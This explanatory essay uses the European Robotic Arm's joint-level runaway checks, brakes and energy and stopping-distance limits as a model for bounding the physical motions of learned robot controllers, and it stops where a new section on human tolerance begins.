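# Joint-level force limits and distributed safety checks on space station arms as a model for bounding learned robot controllers

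## Space station arms, learned controllers and the idea of an action envelope

Space station arms are long, jointed manipulators that move cargo, equipment and sometimes spacewalking astronauts around the outside of a station. The European Robotic Arm (ERA), one of several on the International Space Station, was a European Space Agency (ESA) project and arrived in July 2021. It works close to pressurised modules and astronauts, and a joint that accelerates by mistake could do serious harm before an operator noticed. ERA's designers therefore put checks inside the joints, where simple electronics can cut motor power and let the brakes close.

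Many robots on the ground now take their motion commands from neural networks, whose responses nobody can list in advance. Checks like those on a space station arm might be able to put a hard limit on what such a robot physically does, even when the network's commands are bad. The European Robotic Arm (ERA) is a good worked example because its engineers published the safety design, including speeds, energies and distances.

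### The parts of an arm

ERA has two carbon-fibre limbs joined by an elbow, with a wrist at each outer end. The elbow has one joint and each wrist has three (pitch, yaw and roll), seven in total. Each wrist carries an end effector, the arm's hand. One end effector grips a fixed base point on the station and draws power and data through it, while the other grips the payload. Both ends are alike, so the arm can swap their roles and "walk" along the hull. *The European Robotic Arm*, by Cruijssen, Ellenbroek and colleagues, gives a length of 11.3 m, a mass of 630 kg, a maximum payload of 8,000 kg and a top speed of 10 cm/s. Canadarm2, its larger neighbour, has the same joint arrangement. The Canadian Space Agency's *Canadarm, Canadarm2, and Canadarm3* gives it a length of 17 m, a mass of nearly 1,500 kg and an unloaded speed of 37 cm/s.

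A central computer mounted on the arm coordinates the motion and commands three joint electronics boxes, one for each wrist and one for the elbow.

Each joint contains an electric motor, a gearbox, a brake and two position sensors. One sensor reads the angle of the motor shaft, and the other reads the angle of the joint's output, after the gearbox. The gearbox has a ratio of 1:450, so the motor turns 450 times for each full turn of the joint. If the arm is stretched out to 10 m and only the shoulder moves, a tip speed of 10 cm/s requires a joint speed of 0.01 radians per second, or a little over half a degree per second. The motor then turns at about 43 revolutions per minute. A motor fault is therefore easiest to see on the motor side of the gearbox, where the motion is 450 times larger and has not yet passed through any flexible parts.

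Eight springs press the brake's two friction surfaces together, and only a steady current through a coil holds them apart. If the current fails for any reason, the springs stop the joint without any computer involvement.

### From a planned path to motor torque

A typical ERA motion starts as a mission plan, a file of trajectories that people prepare beforehand. An operator can also give direct motion commands. In either case the central computer works out where each joint should be and sends every moving joint a new setpoint, the position or velocity that the joint should reach at that moment. Bos and Bosman (1998), in *Control of the joint runaway hazard for the European Robotic Arm*, describe the chain from there on:

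1. The central computer sends position setpoints over a duplicated data bus 20 times a second.
2. A microprocessor in the joint electronics receives each one and extrapolates from it, which fills the 50 milliseconds until the next arrives.
3. A second microprocessor compares the wanted velocity with the measured velocity 300 times a second and calculates the motor torque needed to close the gap.
4. The motor drive electronics turn that torque figure into current.

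In textbook form, the two control loops in steps 2 and 3 look like this:

v_ref = v_set + K_p (q_set − q)

τ = K_v (v_ref − v)

Here q and v are the measured angle and velocity, q_set and v_set are the setpoints, τ is the torque, and K_p and K_v are constants that set how hard the joint corrects an error. The central computer never specifies a torque, which instead follows from the difference between where the joint is and where it should be. An ordinary position command can therefore produce a large force if an obstacle blocks the arm. As the setpoints keep advancing, the difference and the torque both grow until the motor reaches its maximum or something else intervenes.

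The joint electronics also have no data on the overall position of the arm. A shoulder turning at 0.01 radians per second moves the tip at 10 cm/s when the arm is stretched to 10 m, but at 2 cm/s when the arm is folded and the tip is 2 m away. The shoulder's sensors give the same reading in both cases. A computer has to combine the angles of all the joints with the geometry of the limbs to calculate the tip's speed or position. On ERA, the central computer does this.

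Robots on the ground divide the work in much the same way. ESA describes a joint controller built around a single signal processor, with one controller per joint. It interpolates between setpoints, controls position, velocity, current and torque, and switches the brake. The higher-level system only has to supply setpoints, and the controller handles them the same way whether they come from a mission plan or a neural network.

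### Learned policies and what they output

A learned policy is a controller that acquires its mapping from sensor readings to motion commands through training, whereas older controllers follow rules written by engineers. The most prominent kind is currently the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a verbal instruction ("put the cup in the sink") and outputs robot motions. Developers usually build one on a network already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Google DeepMind announced a new one on 10 November 2026, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable so far. The robot maker Figure controls its humanoids with another, Helix 02.

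These models usually output an action chunk, a short batch of commands for the next moments, rather than a single command. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) describes a model called NEO-VLA, whose chunks cover 30 time steps. Each step contains, for each arm, seven joint targets, six numbers for a small shift and rotation of the tip, one value for the gripper and 12 targets for the joints of the hand. Eight more values per step cover the base, torso and head. A chunk for a robot with two arms and hands therefore contains 1,800 numbers, none of which is a joint torque.

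NEO-VLA's joint targets are absolute angles, while its tip movements are increments from step to step. Other models allow either. *Rho* (2026), for example, describes an interface that accepts joint or tip commands, absolute or relative. The difference matters a lot for safety because an absolute target can be far from the joint's current angle, so a single wrong number can command a large movement at once. How fast the joint starts to move depends on the control layer below the model.

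Developers also differ in how the model generates the numbers. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes models that output actions as discrete tokens, as if they were words, from models with a separate output stage that produces real-valued chunks directly. Google's RT-2, an early example of the token approach, sorts each action value into one of a fixed set of bins. Binning caps the size of each command, since no value can lie beyond the outermost bin. However, the cap depends on the decoding software working, and it does not limit the force that results when the robot hits an obstacle.

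A robot may run all of a chunk or only the beginning. In the standard scheme, as described in *JEPA-Tuner* (2026), the robot carries out the first few actions, discards the rest and plans again from fresh observations. Some systems run the whole chunk before replanning. *CLIFT* (2026) describes one, a humanoid controlled by Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model in the same DeepMind family that outputs chunks 1.6 seconds long. Nothing that enters the camera's view while a chunk is running changes the policy's commands. In 1.6 seconds, a tip moving at ERA's top speed would cover 16 cm, and one moving at 1 m/s would cover 1.6 m.

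Learned policies work in batches partly because they are slow to compute. *CT-VAM* (2026) notes that running a full vision-language-action model inside the low-level control loop takes a lot of computation, and *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) finds that existing methods mostly work at moderate action frequencies. *TurboVLA* (2026) presents 32 Hz on a single graphics card as an achievement. That is a little faster than ERA's central computer but only about a tenth of the rate of its velocity loop, so something faster has to run between the policy and the motors.

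On many robots the faster layer is a conventional position or velocity controller like the one in ERA's joints, but on some humanoids it is a second neural network. In *CLIFT*, for example, the policy gives target angles for the arms and hands plus a walking velocity and a heading, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score) converts these into commands for every joint. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a system with three layers. The slowest interprets the scene and the instruction, the next outputs joint targets for the full body at 200 Hz, and the lowest runs at 1 kHz and handles balance and contact. The lowest layer is a network of 10 million parameters that Figure says replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code, according to The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. The article also notes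 that Figure gave no error rates for its demonstration.

Helix 02 complicates any plan to confine learning to the top layer of a controller and trust the engineered layers below it. Engineers could analyse all the code and circuitry below ERA's central computer one failure at a time. In a robot like Figure's, training has shaped the commands at almost every level, and the only parts engineers can still analyse this way may be the motor drive, the sensors and the brake.

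### The action envelope

The action envelope is the set of motions, speeds, energies and forces that a robot is permitted to produce, whatever its controller commands. If E is this set, the envelope holds when the robot's actual motion stays inside E for every sequence of commands u that the controller could send, including nonsensical ones.

If a learned policy stays below a certain speed in ten thousand trial runs, the result covers the situations in those runs but is weak evidence of how fast the robot will move in an unfamiliar room or with a corrupted camera image. An action envelope has to hold for command sequences that nobody has seen, so its enforcement cannot depend on the policy working properly.

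The envelope's terms also have to be quantities that sensors can measure or that the hardware fixes, such as motor current, joint speed or distance travelled. ERA's designers limited the kinetic energy the arm could have after two failures and the distance it could travel before standing still. The envelope's purpose, "do not hurt anyone", can't be one of its terms because no comparator circuit can test for it. Somebody has to translate that purpose into numerical limits, and how well the envelope protects people depends on how well those limits capture it.

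A robot's hardware sets part of its action envelope, since no command can change a motor's maximum torque or a limb's length. Checks narrow the envelope further. A weak, slow robot may need few checks, but a strong one that has to work near people can usually do far more than it should be allowed to do.

### Three kinds of failure

What a check can catch depends on where the fault enters the chain from intention to motion.

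In an execution failure, the joint does not follow its setpoint. This happens when a sensor gives a wrong reading, or when a fault in the control hardware or software sends the wrong torque to the motor drive. Bos and Bosman use the term "uncontrolled motion" for any departure from the planned trajectory caused by a failure, even if one joint stops while the others keep moving. They reserve "joint runaway" for failures that make the arm accelerate. In both cases, the failure is visible inside the joint as a difference between the setpoint and the measurement.

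A command failure produces no such disagreement, because the joint follows its setpoint and the setpoint itself is dangerous. Bos and Bosman list errors in the central computer's setpoint calculations among the possible causes of a runaway on ERA. They also list radiation flipping a bit in a chip, which can cause either kind of failure, depending on whether the chip belongs to a joint or to the central computer. A learned policy can cause a command failure without any broken part. It may misread a scene and output a fast swing through the space where a person is standing, and every joint may track its setpoint perfectly. Some of these commands would break a limit on speed or energy. Others, such as a slow movement that traps a hand against a table, stay within every limit until contact begins.

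In task failures, the robot does the wrong thing while its motion stays within all physical limits. ERA's end effector contains a powered tool for turning bolts. If it undoes the wrong bolt at the normal speed and torque, every joint stays within its limits. A household robot that gently puts medicine within a child's reach has failed in the same way. An action envelope can limit how violently a robot carries out a mistaken task, but it contains no information about which task was the right one.

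### What ERA's joints do without the central computer

ERA's joints can stop wild motion on their own, but they can't keep the arm from pressing too hard without higher-level control, although the phrase "joint-level force limits" suggests they do both. Bos and Bosman explain that the designers put the stopping mechanism inside the joints to make it as independent of the central computer as possible and so avoid delay. When a joint detects that it is running away, it cuts its motor current, and then its brake engages.

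ERA handles gentle contact differently, through its central computer. When the arm grips an object, a torque-force sensor in the end effector uses strain gauges to measure forces along three axes and torques about them. According to Cruijssen and colleagues, the readings go to the central computer, and the arm then repositions the end effector to relieve the load. The aim during gripping is to keep forces below 20 N and moments below 20 Nm (Lambooy, Mandersloot and Bentall, 1995, *Some mechanical design aspects of the European Robotic Arm*). The central computer suits this task because relieving a sideways force at the tip takes coordinated movement in several joints, and only that computer has the geometry of the whole arm.

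The joints have a motor current threshold that limits torque, but it is meant to catch a runaway motor. A joint torque well below that of a runaway can still press the tip against something with much more than 20 N. With a 10 m lever, 20 N at the tip corresponds to 200 Nm at the shoulder joint, less than half of the 650 Nm that Bos and Bosman give as the maximum in a failure.

If an engineer copies ERA's joints but replaces the central computer with a learned policy, the joints will still protect against runaway without relying on the policy. But the engineer will have to rebuild contact control somewhere else, because the central computer handled it.

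## How the European Robotic Arm detects and stops a runaway joint

ESA set two safety rules that together require ERA to tolerate two failures. No single failure may lead to loss of life or serious damage, and neither may a second, independent failure of the arm. According to Bos and Bosman, the designers applied the second rule by requiring that if one check fails, at least one other is still active and acts soon enough to prevent the accident. A typical pair of failures is a fault that makes a joint accelerate and the failure of the check that should have caught it.

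The rules are based on the number of failures, regardless of how probable each one is. ECSS (1996), the European space safety standard from the years of ERA's design, takes a similar approach. It centres on a deterministic safety programme and uses probability estimates to support it. NASA's *HR-31*, a requirement for spacecraft that carry people, sets a lower minimum of one tolerated failure and leaves the exact level to the safety analysis. That analysis also determines whether to use similar redundancy (a second copy of the same part) or dissimilar redundancy (a different part that does the same job), both of which ERA uses.

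If the microprocessor that commands a joint's torque also runs the check on that torque, the check is not independent. If that microprocessor freezes while commanding full torque, a single fault causes the runaway and disables the check. ESA's rules count this common-cause failure as one failure, and the arm must survive both it and a second failure.

Safety engineers prefer to eliminate a hazard, then to minimise it, and only then to control what remains. ERA's designers could not eliminate joint runaway, because any hardware and software that turn the mission plan's trajectories into joint motion can fail. They therefore had to control the hazard, and they alternated between analysing the design and improving it. They worked out the effect of each possible component failure and used a fault tree to trace an accident back to its causes. They also analysed failures with a common cause, human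 error and the warning time before an accident.

Companies in many countries built the subsystems, so the safety requirements had to reach each company. *System and Software Safety Analysis for the ERA Control Computer* (Beerthuizen and Kruidhof, 1999) describes how the project passed the requirements down from the whole arm to its subsystems, using user requirements documents and a list of critical functions. The project then verified the requirements from the subsystems up to the complete system, using failure analyses and tests.

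### One check for each stage of control

A motion command passes through the central computer, a position processor and a velocity processor in the joint electronics, and finally the motor drive. ERA has a check at each of these stages:

| Check | What it compares | Where it runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path deviation check | Position and orientation of the arm tip with the planned path | Central computer | 2 Hz |
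| Position tracking error check | Angle at the joint's output with the position setpoint | Position processor in the joint electronics | 20 Hz |
| Velocity tracking error check | Motor speed with the wanted velocity | Velocity processor in the joint electronics | 300 Hz |
| Torque check | Motor current with a threshold | Comparator circuit in the joint electronics | Continuous |

The three joint checks are simple because the joint processors have little computing power. The velocity processor, for example, is an Intel 80C32 with a 27 MHz clock and 16 kB of program memory. Each check amounts to one comparison:

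- Torque check: trip if |i| > i_max
- Velocity tracking error check: trip if |v_ref − v| > e_v
- Position tracking error check: trip if |q_set − q| > e_q

Here i is the motor current, v_ref and v are the wanted and measured velocities, and q_set and q are the wanted and measured angles. The thresholds i_max, e_v and e_q are adjustable.

A rough calculation shows how much the sampling rates matter. If the stretched arm were a uniform rod 10 m long with a mass of 630 kg, its moment of inertia about the shoulder would be 21,000 kg m². The largest failure torque, 650 Nm, would then accelerate the tip at about 0.3 m/s². Between two consecutive samples, the tip would gain 0.1 cm/s at 300 Hz, 1.5 cm/s at 20 Hz and 15 cm/s at 2 Hz, which is more than the arm's normal top speed.

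Some faults in the drive electronics cannot cause a runaway. A bridge of transistors supplies the motor with two-phase alternating current. A short circuit or a broken connection unbalances the bridge, and the motor stops. Bos and Bosman point out that this is still unsafe, because the other joints keep moving and carry the tip off its planned path. They treat it as a lesser concern than a runaway because nothing accelerates and there is more time to react.

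### The torque check

The most hazardous failures produce a high motor torque. The torque check measures the motor current and sends the measurement to a comparator, an electronic circuit that switches its output when one signal exceeds another. If the current passes the threshold, circuit breakers cut it off. The check uses no software, so it still works when a processor has frozen or is running faulty code.

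The designers built the torque check in hardware for two reasons. First, it had to be fast, because catching a high acceleration late leads to a long stopping distance. Second, the velocity processor runs both the velocity control and the velocity tracking error check, so a single fault there could send a high torque to the motor and disable that check at the same time. Bos and Bosman call the torque check the primary barrier against this common-cause failure. Its circuitry is "hot redundant", meaning a second copy is always switched on and measuring, so either copy can cut the current if the other has failed.

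Each of the motor's two phases has its own torque check. Current shifts between the windings as the rotor turns, so checking only one would miss a high current at some rotor angles.

The check infers torque from current and does not measure it at the joint. While the motor is driving the joint at a steady speed, the relation is roughly

τ_joint = N K_t i cos δ − τ_friction

where N is the gear ratio of 450, K_t is the motor's torque per unit of current, and δ is the angle by which the current is out of step with the rotor. Since cos δ is never more than 1 and friction takes away some of the torque, the current gives an upper limit on what the motor delivers. For a runaway check, both errors are on the safe side.

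Current is a less reliable measure of the force the arm exerts on an object. Friction varies with temperature and wear, so the same current may produce a different joint torque from one year to the next. ESA reports that during ERA's first two years in space, the motors and gears became smoother with use and engineers adjusted the arm to cope better with temperature changes. When the joints are braked and the motors are off, the current is zero even if a swinging payload is pulling on the arm.

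The torque check misses two kinds of failure. A joint turning steadily at the wrong speed needs little torque in weightlessness, so its motor current can look normal. The check also misses any runaway whose torque stays below the threshold, which was 300 Nm in the 1998 simulations. A fault producing 290 Nm would accelerate the arm at almost half the maximum rate without tripping the check.

### The velocity tracking error check

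The velocity tracking error check covers much of this gap. It compares the motor's commanded velocity with its actual velocity 300 times a second, using measurements from the resolver, the sensor on the motor shaft. The high rate and the sensor's position make this the fastest check in the joint software. If a control fault produces a moderate unwanted torque, the motor soon turns faster than it should and the check trips.

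However, the check cannot detect a wrong velocity command from the position processor, because the motor will follow the command and the difference between the commanded and actual velocities will stay small. A small steady error can also stay below the threshold indefinitely. With a 10 m arm, an error of 0.001 radians per second at the shoulder would move the tip another 1 cm off course every second.

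According to Cruijssen and colleagues, the resolver also provides the rotor position that the motor's current controller needs to produce the right torque. A faulty resolver could therefore disturb the motor's torque and corrupt the velocity measurement at the same time. The torque check and the position tracking error check don't use the resolver's measurements, so each offers some protection if the resolver fails.

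### The position tracking error check and gearbox wind-up

The position tracking error check compares the angle at the joint's output with the latest setpoint. It is the main protection against a sudden jump in the setpoints from the central computer. If a setpoint jumps, the arm cannot follow at once, and the difference exceeds the threshold. The check is also the only joint check that detects a slow drift or a steady velocity error, since a small velocity error adds up to a larger position error over time.

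The check does not test whether the setpoints themselves are correct, so if the central computer sends a smooth series of setpoints along the wrong path, the joint follows them closely and the check does not detect the error.

The check is also slow, and its rate of 20 Hz is only part of the reason. It measures on the far side of a gearbox that twists under load. A simple model treats the gearbox as a spring:

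τ = c (θ_motor / N − θ_output)

where θ_motor and θ_output are the angles before and after the gearbox, and c is its stiffness. When a fault suddenly applies a high torque, the motor has little inertia of its own and spins up quickly. The limb on the other side is heavy and at first hardly moves. The gearbox winds up until the twist is large enough to push the limb along, and only then does the output angle depart noticeably from its setpoint. The motor current and motor speed show the fault from the beginning.

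When Bos and Bosman simulated a runaway in the shoulder with the position tracking error check alone, the stopping distance was about five times what they had calculated for a rigid arm. The torque and velocity checks did not lose performance in this way.

Hysteresis adds to the delay. The output angle for a given motor angle depends partly on which way the load last pushed the gears, so the threshold has to allow for some harmless mismatch between the two angles. Cruijssen and colleagues report that backlash in the finished arm, including hysteresis, is less than 1 milliradian, or less than 1 cm at the tip of a 10 m arm.

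### Watchdogs

Software checks cannot run on a processor that has stopped, so the joints also have watchdogs, which are timers that the software must signal regularly. If a processor's clock freezes or its program gets stuck in an endless loop, the signals stop and the watchdog brings the joint to a safe state.

Both the position and velocity processors in the joint need watchdog protection. If either fails, the corresponding tracking error check is disabled, and a velocity processor failure can also cause a runaway. In either case the watchdog stops the motion, regardless of what the processor was doing when it failed.

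A watchdog only tests whether the software is still running. A program that calculates the wrong torque 300 times a second can keep resetting the watchdog's timer on schedule, so the other checks have to catch the error.

### The path deviation check

The joint checks compare each joint with its own setpoint, without calculating where the tip is. The path deviation check runs in the central computer twice a second. It calculates the tip's position and orientation from the measured angles of all the joints and the arm's geometry, then compares the result with the planned path. Operators can adjust the allowed deviation.

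Close to the station, the computer instead calculates the error from a camera image of an optical target at the arm's destination. This is more accurate than using joint angles alone, which don't show how heat can deform the limbs, how loads can bend them, or how small misalignments add up along the arm. When the arm is in contact with something, the central computer also monitors the torque-force sensor.

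Bos and Bosman describe the path deviation check as the most sensitive check for low-acceleration failures. They note that most failures produce a temporary or steady error without making the arm accelerate. The joint thresholds have to be wide enough to allow normal control errors, so small deviations can go undetected there. The path deviation software is also independent of failures inside the joints.

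This check is less independent of the central computer, which also calculates the setpoints. If that computer stops, so does the check. If a wrong limb length enters both the setpoint calculation and the calculation of the tip position, the two errors may cancel out, and the check will miss that the arm is off course. The camera helps because it supplies a measurement from outside the arm.

The check also cannot detect errors in the data behind the plan, so an arm can follow its planned path exactly and still arrive at the wrong place. In May 2023, ERA was moving an airlock between two modules of the station when ESA's team on the ground noticed that the target's location and orientation did not match the database. According to ESA, the engineers discussed the risks with their counterparts, changed the parameters and completed the transfer.

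### How the checks cover for one another

Having several checks helps because a single fault can both cause a runaway and disable one of the checks. For example, if the velocity processor freezes and leaves a command for maximum torque at the motor drive, the joint runs away and the velocity tracking error check stops working. The torque check then opens the circuit breakers. If one copy of the torque check has also failed, the second copy opens them, and the watchdog provides another way to stop the joint.

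The same fault is harder to handle if the processor freezes while commanding 250 Nm. The torque check never trips because the current is below its threshold. The watchdog should stop the joint, but if it fails too, the only fast check left is the position tracking error check, which can still act because it runs on the other processor. In the simulations, it stopped a runaway of just under 300 Nm in 38 cm, just inside the 40 cm limit for motion away from the station.

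Four checks and a watchdog guard the joint, but only some of them respond to a given fault, and fewer respond quickly enough, so the total overstates the protection against any one failure. To judge whether a design tolerates two failures, an engineer has to count the checks that would work against each fault.

### From the failure to a standstill

Bos and Bosman divide a runaway into phases:

1. The arm moves normally.
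2. A failure occurs and the joint begins to accelerate.
3. A check detects the runaway, but the acceleration continues until the joint cuts its motor current.
4. The current is off and the acceleration ends. The failed joint coasts while the other joints carry on with their planned motion.
5. After a short mechanical delay, the brake engages and slows the failed joint.
6. The central computer learns that the joint has failed and orders an emergency stop of all the others.
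7. The whole arm comes to rest.

For a rigid arm with only one moving joint, the distance from the failure to standstill is approximately

d = v₀t₁ + ½at₁² + v₁t₂ + v₁²/(2b), with v₁ = v₀ + at₁

Here v₀ is the tip speed before the failure, a is the acceleration the failure causes, t₁ is the time until the current is off, t₂ is the delay before the brake takes hold, and b is the deceleration under braking. The distance covered while accelerating grows with the square of t₁, and a longer t₁ also raises the speed v₁ from which the brake has to stop the arm.

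This is why the joints cut their own current without waiting for a command from the central computer. Sending a message to the computer and a command back would lengthen t₁, and the stop would depend on a working data connection. Such a connection can be unreliable. ESA reports that in ERA's first weeks of operation, the arm's computer initially received either no data or too many errors in the power channels, and engineers ran many tests before restoring all of them.

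People can also stop the arm. The control panel for spacewalkers has an emergency stop button that applies all the brakes and sends the station a request to switch off the arm's power. But a person might take a second to notice the problem and press the button, and in the rough calculation above, a tip that starts at 10 cm/s reaches about 40 cm/s in that time.

The brakes engage whenever they lose current, including when a breaker trips, a cable breaks or a power supply fails. If they needed current to engage, the arm couldn't brake after losing power. The brake springs press with about 85 N, roughly the weight of 9 kg on Earth. This force is enough partly because the brake sits on the motor side of the gearbox, which multiplies the braking torque at the joint.

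One weakness of this arrangement is that the springs have to move a part before braking begins, which causes the delay in phase 5. The surfaces are also only 0.25 to 0.30 mm apart when the brake is open. A small switch detects whether they are touching, and Cruijssen and colleagues stress that its signal must be very reliable.

The brake holds the motor shaft, but the limb is connected to that shaft through a gearbox that twists under load. When the motor stops, the limb can continue a little way and then swing back as the gearbox unwinds. Bos and Bosman's simulations show the tip overshooting and oscillating after the brakes have engaged. They found that all three pitch joints stored energy in this way, including the two that had not failed.

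Braking one joint does not bring the arm's tip to rest, so the other joints also need a reliable way to stop. The failed joint reports its condition to the central computer, which stops the others, and a watchdog protocol provides a second way to stop them. Stopping the other joints therefore depends on communication beyond the failed joint.

### Three joints in one box

ERA's elbow joint has its own electronics, but each wrist has one electronics box for its pitch, yaw and roll joints, so "joint-level checks" does not mean that every joint has separate electronics. Each wrist box drives its three motors independently and contains two circuit boards for redundancy, according to Cruijssen and colleagues.

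If the shared box loses power, the brakes on all three joints engage, so that failure does not matter much. A fault that disables the checks but leaves the power on would be more serious because it could affect all three joints at once. ESA's separate joint controller avoids this problem by giving each joint its own unit, with its own hardware watchdog and current watchdog. An engineer copying ERA therefore has to check which parts the joints share, including the power supply and the circuit board. Separate units would still not protect against a programming error if they all ran the same software.

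### What the 1998 simulations found

Bos and Bosman wrote while ERA was still in development, and they call their simulation data preliminary. They used the ERA Simulation Facility, a detailed computer model of the arm that includes the flexibility of the gearboxes and limbs. They simulated a runaway in the shoulder pitch joint with the arm stretched out, which puts the tip farthest from the joint, and repeated it at twice the normal speed and with a payload of 3,000 kg. They also simulated a runaway at the hand end of the arm.

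With no payload and the maximum failure torque at the shoulder, the stopping distance was about four times as long with the position tracking error check as with the torque or velocity check. At the hand, where less inertia lies beyond the joint, the stopping distance was about the same with all three checks. This supports the explanation that wind-up causes the delay, since a lighter load twists the gearbox less.

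Bos and Bosman first modelled the phases of a runaway in a spreadsheet that ignored flexibility, and it predicted a shorter stopping distance with the heavy payload than without it. The full simulation showed that wind-up in the gearbox and limbs lengthens the stopping distance when the inertia is higher. A rigid-arm model can therefore be wrong about the direction of an effect as well as its size.

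They had not yet simulated the path deviation check. They expected wind-up to delay it too, and warned that its stopping distance for a runaway could become unacceptably large. This check therefore can't safely be relied on to stop fast failures, even though it is the best one for slow errors.

Their conclusion that ERA meets its requirements for joint runaway is explicitly tentative, and they planned to simulate more joints and arm positions and to test real hardware. The clearest result is that stopping distance depends more on the arm's speed before the failure than on the motor's strength, because the fast checks end the acceleration early. With the velocity tracking error check, cutting the failure torque by more than half shortened the stopping distance by only 1 cm, while doubling the initial speed doubled it.

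## Setting limits on energy, speed and stopping distance

ERA's limits on energy and stopping distance must still hold after two failures. According to Bos and Bosman, they depend on how close the arm is to the station:

| Situation | Maximum energy | Maximum stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Free motion, away from the station | 4.0 J | 40 cm |
| Close to the station or touching it | 0.5 J | 15 cm |

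For comparison, a 1 kg object has about 4 J after falling 40 cm on Earth, and 0.5 J after falling 5 cm.

During free motion, cosmonauts must also stay more than 80 cm away from every moving part. That is twice the allowed stopping distance, so a runaway arm that stops within its limit should not reach them. Close to the station, a runaway will probably end in a collision because the end effector has to come within centimetres of its target. The only remedy there is to move slowly enough that the collision is weak. A low speed also limits the energy that builds up in the gearboxes and limbs if the arm pushes against something.

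### From energy to speed

A joint cannot measure joules, but it can measure how fast it turns, so the designers had to convert the energy limit into a speed limit. Kinetic energy is E = ½mv², which gives

v_max = √(2 E_max / m)

Bos and Bosman simulated a 3,000 kg payload moving at 4 cm/s. The payload alone has ½ × 3,000 × 0.04² = 2.4 J of kinetic energy and would reach 4 J at about 5.2 cm/s.

The arm's own motion adds to this. If the stretched arm is again treated as a uniform rod swinging about the shoulder, it has the same energy as a 210 kg mass at the tip. Including it gives these rough upper limits:

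| Payload | Equivalent mass at the tip | Tip speed at 4.0 J | Tip speed at 0.5 J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 kg | 19.5 cm/s | 6.9 cm/s |
| 3,000 kg | 3,210 kg | 5.0 cm/s | 1.8 cm/s |
| 8,000 kg | 8,210 kg | 3.1 cm/s | 1.1 cm/s |

ERA's maximum speed therefore changes with the payload, and someone has to enter the correct mass. If the mission plan listed a 3,000 kg payload as 300 kg, the calculation would permit the arm's top speed of 10 cm/s. At that speed, the arm and payload would have 16 J of kinetic energy, four times the limit, even if every joint worked correctly.

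### Leaving room for a runaway

The speeds in the table apply after two failures, so the commanded speed has to leave room for what the motor adds before the joint cuts its current. If the motor accelerates the tip at a rate a for a time t₁, the commanded speed v₀ has to satisfy

v₀ ≤ √(2 E_max / m) − a t₁

At the largest failure torque, 650 Nm, the shoulder pushes the tip of the stretched arm with 65 N. In the rigid-rod model, an empty arm that starts at 10 cm/s reaches 4 J after about 0.3 s and 4.5 cm of travel. With a 3,000 kg payload and a starting speed of 4 cm/s, it reaches 4 J after about 0.5 s and 2.2 cm.

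The joint has to cut its current within that time. The value of t₁ should come from the slowest check the design relies on, since the second failure may disable the fastest one. The path deviation check runs only every half second, so the entire 0.3 s available to the empty arm could pass between two checks.

### Simulated and measured stopping distances

Bos and Bosman's preliminary simulations gave the following stopping distances in centimetres. "Full" means the maximum failure torque, and "reduced" means a torque just below the torque check's 300 Nm threshold.

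| Failed joint, payload and initial tip speed | Failure torque | Torque check | Velocity tracking error check | Position tracking error check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder, none, 10 cm/s | Full | 10 | 9 | 40 |
| Shoulder, none, 10 cm/s | Reduced | No trip | 8 | 38 |
| Shoulder, none, 20 cm/s | Full | 17 | 18 | 65 |
| Shoulder, 3,000 kg, 4 cm/s | Full | 14 | 11 | 18 |
| Shoulder, 3,000 kg, 4 cm/s | Reduced | No trip | 13 | 40 |
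| Hand end, none, 10 cm/s | Full | 10 | 7 | 10 |

At ERA's normal speeds, the torque and velocity checks stop the arm well within 40 cm. The position check has almost no margin, because it needs the full 40 cm to stop the arm with the heavy payload and the reduced torque.

In that case, the arm travels farther in the weaker runaway than in the full-torque runaway, which the position check stops in 18 cm. An engineer who simulates only the strongest fault would miss this. Bos and Bosman do not explain the difference, but part of the reason may be that a weak torque takes longer to produce a position error large enough to trip the check, while the arm continues along its path.

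The results also include distances but no peak energies, so they don't show whether the arm stays below 4 J when only the position check is left to stop it.

On ERA, the initial speed matters more than the torque only if a check cuts the current quickly. In the rigid-rod model, a full-torque runaway raises the tip speed from 10 to only 11.5 cm/s if the current is off after 0.05 s, so the brake mostly removes speed the arm already had. If the current stays on for 0.5 s, the tip reaches about 25 cm/s, and its braking distance at the same deceleration is more than six times the distance from 10 cm/s.

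Bos and Bosman suggest that ERA could move faster in free motion if people and objects stayed farther away. At 20 cm/s, the 65 cm stopping distance under the position check would leave only 15 cm of the present 80 cm separation. The rod model also gives the empty arm 4.2 J of kinetic energy at that speed before any failure. More separation would make up for the longer stopping distance, but ESA would also have to relax the energy limit.

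Cruijssen and colleagues report that engineers later measured stopping distances of 4 to 7.5 cm on real hardware, with and without a payload. The requirement was at most 15 cm for any part of the arm at a tip speed of 10 cm/s. This is encouraging, but the test was an emergency stop, and they do not mention an injected runaway. The measured distances therefore cover the brake delay and the braking, but not the acceleration that comes first in a runaway. The simulated distance of 9 or 10 cm includes that acceleration, so one would expect it to be longer.

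### The same limit on a faster arm

An arm in a workshop or kitchen is far lighter than ERA. Its effective mass, the mass that determines how hard it hits an object at a given speed, might be 5 kg. With 4 J of kinetic energy, it could move at √(2 × 4 / 5) = 1.26 m/s, more than 12 times ERA's top speed.

The lighter arm's higher speed leaves less time for checks. ERA's tip moves 5 cm between two samples of a 2 Hz check, while the lighter arm's tip would move 63 cm. Even at 20 Hz, it would move 6 cm. A learned policy that works in chunks may not react any sooner. With chunks of a third of a second, as in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), the tip would travel 42 cm per chunk.

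A runaway is also much more abrupt. If the arm can push with 100 N at its tip, it would accelerate from rest at 20 m/s² and gain 4 J within 4 cm. The formula for the commanded speed gives a safe starting speed of 1.06 m/s if the current is off after 10 ms, but only 0.26 m/s if it takes 50 ms. On a light, strong arm, the runaway torque can therefore matter as much as the initial speed.

Gravity is another source of energy that ERA doesn't have to deal with. If a joint goes limp, a 5 kg load gains 4 J by falling 8 cm.

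Manufacturers publish some of the data needed for these calculations. Epson's *Appendix B*, part of a robot manual, graphs stopping time and distance at three speeds, three loads and three arm extensions. Like ERA's hardware test, the graphs cover stops from normal motion, so an engineer has to add the effect of a runaway.

### Starting from what a person can tolerate

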